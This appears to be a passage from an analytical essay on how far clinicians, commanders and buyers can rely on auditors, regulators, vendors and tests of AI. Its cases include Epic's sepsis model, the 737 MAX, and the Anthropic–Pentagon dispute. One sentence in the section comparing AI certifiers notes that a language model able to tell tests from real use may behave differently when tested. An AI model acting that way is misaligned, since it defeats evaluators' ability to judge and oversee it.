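An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to showing how often certifiers get things wrong than lawsuits over a single scandal can. Certain industrial plants there had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues describe what happened when they and the regulator changed this arrangement for some plants.

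They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, the experiment made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool of money;
- other engineers went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

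Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. When the researchers had the measurements repeated, 59% of plants were over the limit. So out of every 100 plants, auditors gave clean reports to 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A plant with a clean report was therefore still more likely than not to be breaking the law.

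Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. This suggests the main problem was the old system rather than a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

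The experiment made the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might have had little effect if nobody had repeated their measurements. The result still means that the hospital may learn very little from "an independent company tested it" if the vendor chose the company, paid it and could replace it next year.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, these were Boeing engineers. This is practical because the FAA lacks the staff to check everything and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. But 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 said they had experienced undue pressure, according to a 2020 report on the aircraft by the transportation committee of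 the US House of Representatives.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. MCAS read the plane's angle from only one of the plane's two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it force the nose down repeatedly.

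In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for pilot training agreed, without knowing that Boeing had extended the software to low speeds. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences from the older 737 small, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

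Most airline pilots therefore did not know that MCAS existed. They also did not know that it relied on only one of the plane's two sensors, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when it misfired in a simulator, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. On most of the planes, the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work. A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

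Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed their pilot to let others inspect his aircraft. The MAX pilots relied on others in the same way, and it left them unable to understand MCAS. They would not have needed much expertise, since they could have learned what it did and how to switch it off from a page in the manual. But they could not ask about a system they had never heard of. The medical director could be in the same position if the vendor added a function to the alarm after the regulator's review without telling anyone.

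### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the first laws to require outside audits of AI. Employers who use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotions must have had those tools audited for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Auditors must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but Langenbucher notes that they need no licence or other credential.

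The central measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a low one and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the others may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that largely replace or strongly influence human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or has decided it is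 exempt.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

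The law has produced a few public reports and a standard way of calculating one ratio. Neither the study nor the review measured whether hiring became fairer, and too few employers published audits to show whether the auditors were honest. Careful rules about who may be an auditor achieve little if companies can decide that they don't need an audit.

### How AI certifiers differ

PIP and the 737 MAX are famous because they went badly wrong, while certifiers that refuse bad products seldom make the news, so these cases can't show how often certifiers fail. The Gujarat evidence provides a rate, but only for one kind of audit in one state. Langenbucher gives several reasons why AI certifiers may behave differently from the financial auditors on whom gatekeeper theory is based.

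The meanings of "fairness" and "explainability" are much less settled than the vocabulary financial auditors share with the companies they audit, and an AI audit may need lawyers and programmers who first have to learn to understand each other. The rules are also new and often vague. In the United States, for example, federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to check conventional hiring tests for discrimination, but Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* points out that no federal body has done the same for machine learning tools, so companies are filling the gap themselves. An AI certifier often has to predict how a rule will apply, and may be wrong even if it is careful and honest.

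AI certifiers also do different jobs. Some are consultants, whom nobody expects to be independent of their clients, while others check one product against a narrow list of requirements. Buyers may take either kind of approval to mean that the whole system is sound. The firms likely to know the most about AI may have little reputation to lose, and a start-up might win business by being lenient. A large accounting firm has a reputation to protect, but it may also sell consulting to the companies it certifies.

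These differences weaken the argument from reputation, which works only if outsiders can eventually see that a certifier was wrong. AI certifiers rarely publish their methods, so Langenbucher would require them to publish both their methods and a short certificate or score for each client. She opposes strict liability because certifiers often see only part of a system and courts would have no settled standard to apply. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers pick their own auditors and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, but it would have trouble pricing the risk of a new system with no claims history.

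The comparison with Gujarat holds best where someone can repeat the measurement. A second team can run the sepsis alarm on the same patients' records and count the cases it missed, much as the engineers went back and measured the chimneys again. A claim that a hiring tool is "fair" is harder to check this way, because two honest auditors may choose different measures of fairness. Unannounced inspections are also harder to apply to large language models. One would have caught PIP's staff before they could hide the gel, but a model that can tell a test from real use may change its behaviour whenever it is being tested.

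The 737 MAX case most resembles those where a developer's own staff do the checking and an outside body mostly accepts their work. It is a weaker guide to how buyers would find out about a failure. Investigators recover flight recorders after a crash, and two similar crashes within five months were impossible to overlook. If the sepsis alarm misses a few more patients than it should, each death may look like an ordinary death from sepsis, and the vendor and certifier may lose no business.

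A single hospital can't do much about who pays the certifier. Fifty hospitals that use the same sepsis alarm could pay into a common fund, have someone other than the vendor assign the testers at random, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Together they would also have enough sepsis cases to notice if the alarm was getting worse.

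## What do clinicians rely on when they use AI?

A nurse responding to an AI sepsis alarm relies on work that other people did earlier. The developer compared the alarm's predictions with the records of past patients. The regulator read the developer's account of those tests and allowed the alarm to be sold. The hospital's purchasing committee compared prices, made sure the alarm would work with the hospital's record system, and read the developer's and regulator's documents. The nurse then has to decide whether the alert is right about this patient. Quite possibly nobody has checked how well the alarm works on this hospital's patients, and everyone involved could assume that someone else had.

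### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, the software company Epic released a sepsis model that gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of sepsis cases a model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible alert threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, counting a tie as half. A model that scored patients at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

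Suppose a model gives two patients with sepsis scores of 8 and 4, and three patients without it scores of 6, 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of these pairs, all except the 4 and the 6, so the model's AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only 843 of the flagged stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and in most of those the patient received antibiotics in good time anyway. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis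 whose treatment was late, so staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had calculated its figure by identifying sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model had learned to find the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in, because a warning is of little use by then. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that didn't matter to hospitals or patients.

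A medical director could have checked Epic's honesty and competence, found both sound, and still badly overestimated its sepsis model. She also needed to ask what Epic had counted as a case of sepsis, and whether the model's score came before or after the doctor suspected sepsis. A doctor can ask both questions without knowing any statistics.

An independent test elsewhere might not have helped her either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

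### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. The first independent test of the new version at several health systems appeared the following February. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four of them:

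| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 held up this time, and the new version beat the original at all four sites. But a buyer could have learned very little about the alerts from the AUC alone. MetroHealth had the best AUC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. A hospital like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

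The model cannot produce a reliable score in the first hour, before a blood count comes back, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then (last column). These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives advance warning of about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Many of the excluded patients arrive visibly ill and may not need an alarm, but a nurse who knew only the 60% figure would trust the absence of an alarm more than she should.

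The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test it on its own patients.

### What clearance requires

In the United States, a hospital might rely on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to settle such questions. The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell, and its list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Nearly all reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale but doesn't have to try it on patients first. If the evidence for the older product was weak, the evidence for the new one can be weak too.

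Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Only three of those trials mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. The search relied on links in the FDA's own summaries, so it may have missed some trials.

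Far more devices have had some test of their accuracy. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 505 of 903 devices, or 56%, had a clinical performance study. Another 218 had none, and the public documents for the other 180 didn't make clear whether a study had been done. So a director can't infer from an alarm's FDA clearance that anyone tested it in a clinic, let alone that it helped patients.

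Recalls give some idea of what clearance misses. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Most recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after allowing for factors such as the type of company and medical specialty.

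Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in recall rates, 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. The gap shrank once they accounted for other features of the devices. For one typical kind of device, they estimated a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. The link between missing studies and recalls is therefore plausible but far from certain. Recalls are also a crude measure for devices such as sepsis alarms, because the cases they miss can easily go unnoticed.

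### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Hospitals can test a tool before clinicians use it, but Wong and colleagues, citing a national survey, say that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models in 2023, and most of these got them from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked it for bias, meaning whether it worked worse for some groups of patients.

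Roughly four in ten hospitals that used such models had therefore not checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals with healthier finances, and those in a larger system, were more likely to have checked. The hospitals least likely to check, poor independent ones, may well have the patients who differ most from the developer's.

### When the advice is wrong

The clinician is the last person who can catch a fault that everyone earlier in the chain has missed. Several experiments have tested how well clinicians catch faults by deliberately giving them incorrect AI advice.

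Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American hospital clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe and might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these or none. For the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. The 62% came from the first three cases each clinician saw, so case order may explain some of the difference.

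The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to a version of the AI that showed a message deferring to the clinician in place of its wrong predictions. This partly restored their accuracy, but they left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message was not evidence either way about the patient. A sepsis alarm is silent most of the time, and its silence may reassure a nurse in the same way.

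Neither training nor experience seems to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience only partly protected the readers. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

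A larger experiment on sepsis, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for hope. It built on an AI system that recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Judged on the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations were better overall than the treatment the patients' own doctors gave, but significantly worse in some kinds of complicated case. The researchers then gave 228 intensive care physicians six complicated cases for which a panel of sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

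Physicians who always followed the system's recommendation would have chosen the best treatment 32% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose the best treatment 56% of the time, often by picking something slightly different from the recommendation. A few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. Physicians without AI chose the best treatment 47% of the time, but the difference from 56% was not statistically significant. Physicians could clearly improve on poor advice, but it isn't clear that the advice was better than none. They could also adjust a dose slightly, whereas a nurse can only act on an alert or not.

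AI advice can be harder to resist when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 skin doctors answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But some doctors who had been right switched to the system's wrong answer. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such conflicts when none of the sources seemed to support the system, and in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. Still, the doctors had looked at the sources and judged them for themselves, as a careful reader of a test report would.

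In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians rejected the system's advice 104 times and made the right diagnosis in only 33 of those cases. When they changed their minds and accepted its advice, they were right 96% of the time. These results count against advising clinicians to override AI more often. Clinicians need to know when to override it, and an accurate system gives them few chances to learn this.

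All of these experiments used written cases, images or questions, whereas doctors treating a patient can order another test or ask a colleague. Some experiments also included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Even so, the results are evidence against treating "a doctor makes the final decision" as a substitute for testing the tool. The director should assume that if the alarm has a fault, her staff will often miss it.

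### When the law expects a doctor to rely on AI

Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines that were demonstrably better at diagnosis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor who ignores a tool is not negligent just because the tool is better than most doctors on average.

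English courts judge doctors by the *Bolam* test of 1957. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, and the later *Bolitho* case made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis. On Berz's account, a doctor's position depends on what other institutions have done and on what they have told her:

- She *may* use a tool if it has regulatory approval, it suits the patient and the patient has given informed consent.
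- She may *have to* use it if a body such as NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, has also endorsed it, and she has clear information in advance about its purpose, data and limitations.
- She may have to follow a particular output, or explain why she didn't, if she can also understand in clinical terms why the tool produced it.
- She must *not* use a tool that lacks approval, or blindly follow an output that contradicts the other signs of illness.

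Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI. One reason is that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. Another is that high average performance can hide poor results for minorities or people with rare conditions, who would be harmed while everyone else benefits. Regulatory approval alone creates no duty, because it gives doctors less assurance about an AI tool than about a drug.

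Epic's model supports the demand for information in advance, because it looked much better before anyone asked how the company had defined sepsis. The demand for an explanation of each output is harder to defend, because a doctor could lawfully disregard a thoroughly tested and endorsed tool for being opaque, even if her patients would do better if she followed it. Pozzi and colleagues, who described harmful epistemic dependence, concluded the opposite, that a nurse who can't check an alert ought to comply. Explanations may not protect patients much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not undo the harm. Berz accepts that explanations can overwhelm doctors, and wants designers to show which facts about the patient drove a score and whether the patient is unlike those in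 the training data.

According to Berz, a doctor who follows an endorsed tool is normally acting reasonably, provided she heeds its known limitations. The hospital also needs to keep records. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital similarly if it failed in a duty to record its AI system's advice and how staff responded.

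### Warnings to doctors and the views of jurors

Under the *learned intermediary doctrine* in American law, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. It is unsettled how far the doctrine covers AI software that a hospital buys. If it does, a vendor that told the hospital about the alarm's trouble with kidney patients might have a defence against a claim that it failed to warn the family. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can use the warning. That is reasonable for a drug's side effects, but the mammogram readers did not know which suggestions to distrust, and a general warning that the software makes mistakes would have done little to help them tell.

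Jurors' expectations may push doctors towards following AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a patient was harmed. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard treatment, but doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment, and gave standard treatment instead, gained no similar protection.

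In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. Telling them how often the system made mistakes weakened this effect. Real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it, so their verdicts could differ. But a radiologist who knows of these results has a reason to go along with an AI flag she doubts, since jurors may judge her more harshly if she overrules it and it turns out to be correct.

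### Who clinicians hold responsible

*Should Physicians Take the Rap?* (Lang, Kostick-Quenet and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 14 cardiologists and 6 nurse coordinators who treat advanced heart failure. The interviews covered opaque AI tools and responsibility gaps, in which harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it. Some clinicians thought such tools create a gap, while others denied it or thought it made no difference to medical decisions. But all 20 said that if anyone was responsible for using the tool and for its results, it was the physician.

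It was not always clear whether the physicians thought being held to account was fair or merely inevitable. Lang and colleagues doubt that the physicians' view of their responsibility is adequate. Twenty specialists in one field can't speak for all clinicians, but their position resembles that of the commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, who accepted responsibility for a weapon they overestimated. The physicians would meet part (b) of the tracing condition because they expect others to hold them to account. To meet part (a), they would also need to know how the tool affects patients like theirs, which many hospitals have never measured.

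## What do military commanders rely on when they use AI?

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human input, has to judge in advance how it will behave. Nearly everything she knows about the weapon comes from engineers, testers and lawyers. She may never see what it attacks, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI system's advice can usually examine the patient again.

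Suppose a general is considering a drone that searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list of six things she would have to consider first from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia:

1. how the drone's range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
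2. whether it can comply with the laws of war in this particular place;
3. whether the mission may need closer human supervision than usual;
4. whether she or her staff could switch the drone off immediately;
5. whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take control of it;
6. how much training its operators have had, both technical and in the laws of war.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage everything on this list just because official procedures require it. They base this doubt on the list's difficulty rather than on a test of what commanders know. The list is certainly difficult, since the fifth item alone could occupy a team of security specialists for months. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also worry that commanders who depend on computers may not feel accountable for the results, which part (b) of the tracing condition requires.

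### Is it enough to follow the procedure?

The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks existing procedures can solve the problem. Before a NATO commander decides on an attack, staff work out what the commander wants to achieve, study possible targets, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. Roorda argues that commanders who follow this process properly will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If a commander uses one elsewhere, responsibility traces back to that decision. On this view, nobody needs to approve each attack just before it happens, although other scholars, such as Peter Asaro, insist that somebody must.

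Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from far away and long beforehand, but they object that Roorda assumes today's procedures will be enough for any future weapon. The weak point is probably the step where staff match the weapon to the target. If the staff wrongly believe that the drone almost never mistakes a tractor for a launcher, they can complete every step correctly and still kill farmers. The procedure ensures that somebody asks how the drone will behave, but the answer has to come from people who have studied the drone.

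### Who answers which question

Lawyers are among the first to examine a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use and can attach conditions to their approval, such as keeping a drone away from towns. States don't have to publish their reviews, so an ally who buys the weapon may have to rely on the seller's account of what the lawyers concluded.

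Testers then check whether the drone meets its specification and how it performs when ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. Suppose they find that it recognises 95% of rocket launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for launchers. In a desert with 20 launchers and 100 civilian vehicles, it would attack about 19 launchers and one civilian vehicle. In farmland at harvest time, with 20 launchers and 2,000 tractors and lorries, it would attack about 19 launchers and 20 civilian vehicles. The testers' figures could be accurate in both places, but only the general's staff would know that the harvest had filled the area with civilian vehicles.

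Test figures from one place may not hold in another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A drone trained and tested in the desert could have learned a similar shortcut, and more tests in the desert would not reveal it.

In the United States, senior officials also have to approve most autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the defence department reissued in January 2023, requires approval from three of them before formal development starts and from three again before troops receive the weapon. It exempts some defensive systems, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. It calls for realistic testing, new tests when the software changes, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Designers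 must make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

Finally, operators receive training, and Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. For the general, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Source | What she can learn from it | What she still has to judge |
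|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether the drone is lawful in its expected uses, and on what conditions | Whether her mission is one of those uses |
| Testing | How often it makes mistakes, and how well it resisted hacking, in the test conditions | Whether her area and her enemy resemble those in the tests |
| Senior approval | That officials found the design and the tests acceptable | Whether anything has changed since then |
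| Training | What operators should do if the drone misbehaves | Whether her own operators are ready, and whether they can reach the drone in time |
| Legal adviser | What the law requires, given the facts about the drone and the area | Whether those facts are right |

So other people can largely settle Saxon's fifth item for the commander, along with the technical half of the first. The second, third and fourth depend on the place and the day.

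The chain is weaker for AI that only recommends targets. The directive's senior review covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so it would not cover a language model that sorts intelligence reports and suggests what to strike. Lawyers disagree about whether such software is a weapon, or a "means or method of warfare", that needs a review under Article 36. The usual safeguard is that a person decides, but a court brief described in a Tech Justice Law Project press release argues that operators cannot meaningfully review recommendations drawn from terabytes of data. The brief infers from the speed and scale of strikes in Iran that armed forces are deferring to AI in practice. Speed alone doesn't prove this, because staff may have checked many targets in advance. Deference is still plausible, because the clinicians who accepted bad AI advice had far more time per case.

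### The loss of Nimrod XV230

A chain of this kind does not guarantee that anyone in it has checked properly. On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had no AI, but several organisations had recently vouched for its safety.

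They had done so in a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems prepared the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence prepared the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

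Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009). It missed the danger that destroyed XV230, although that danger had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but it presented the work to the ministry as complete without saying how many there were. QinetiQ's representative supported signing off the safety case without having read BAE's reports, and the ministry's team then accepted it. Haddon-Cave thought that most of those involved regarded the task as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying.

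A hot-air duct had already burst in another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". He concluded that the loss of XV230 was avoidable and held BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the ministry's team responsible.

An officer who looked at the file in 2005 would have seen what looked like three checks: the manufacturer had analysed the hazards, an independent adviser had endorsed the analysis and the ministry had accepted it. The endorsement and the acceptance added almost nothing to the manufacturer's analysis, just as a certifier adds almost nothing by copying another certifier's verdicts.

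Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". Some of these questions would have needed no engineering knowledge, such as how many hazards were still open or which reports the adviser had read. The general could similarly ask the drone's testers how many failures they never explained, and ask the officials who approved the drone whether they read the test report or only a summary.

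### When the vendor itself advises against a use

BAE Systems gave its customer an overly favourable impression of its work. In 2026, by contrast, a vendor told the US defence department that a product was not good enough for one possible use.

The vendor was Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to replace these limits with permission for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that the company did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On 26 February, Amodei (2026)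 wrote publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

The department did not argue that Claude was ready for this. Its spokesman said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, ARY News reported in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The dispute was mainly about who should decide. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over the armed forces' operational decisions, according to Deseret News (2026). When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, he designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred its products from the department's work.

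The courts have disagreed about this penalty. In August the California court held that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 in September to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court in October, and the case was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Both cases concern what the government may do to a supplier and do not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets.

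A commander who receives such a warning has good reason to take it seriously. The vendor has seen how the model behaves in training and testing, and Amodei said his proposals came from knowledge of its "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The warning also deserves more weight than a vendor's praise of its own product, because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest and could have lost the company an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

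But there are reasons not to treat the warning as conclusive. Anthropic also told the department that dropping its limits would betray the company's founding purpose, so it might have had moral objections even to a reliable model. However, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. His statement gave no error rates. Anthropic also could not directly see how the department used Claude, so the department may have known more about how the model performed in military work.

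The commander could therefore ask the vendor which failures it has seen, and then have her own side's testers look for them under the conditions she expects. If the model does well in those tests, she has a reason to think that the vendor was too cautious. If nobody has run them, the vendor's warning is the best evidence she has. (The contract is a separate matter, because a use can be safe and still break the terms of sale.)

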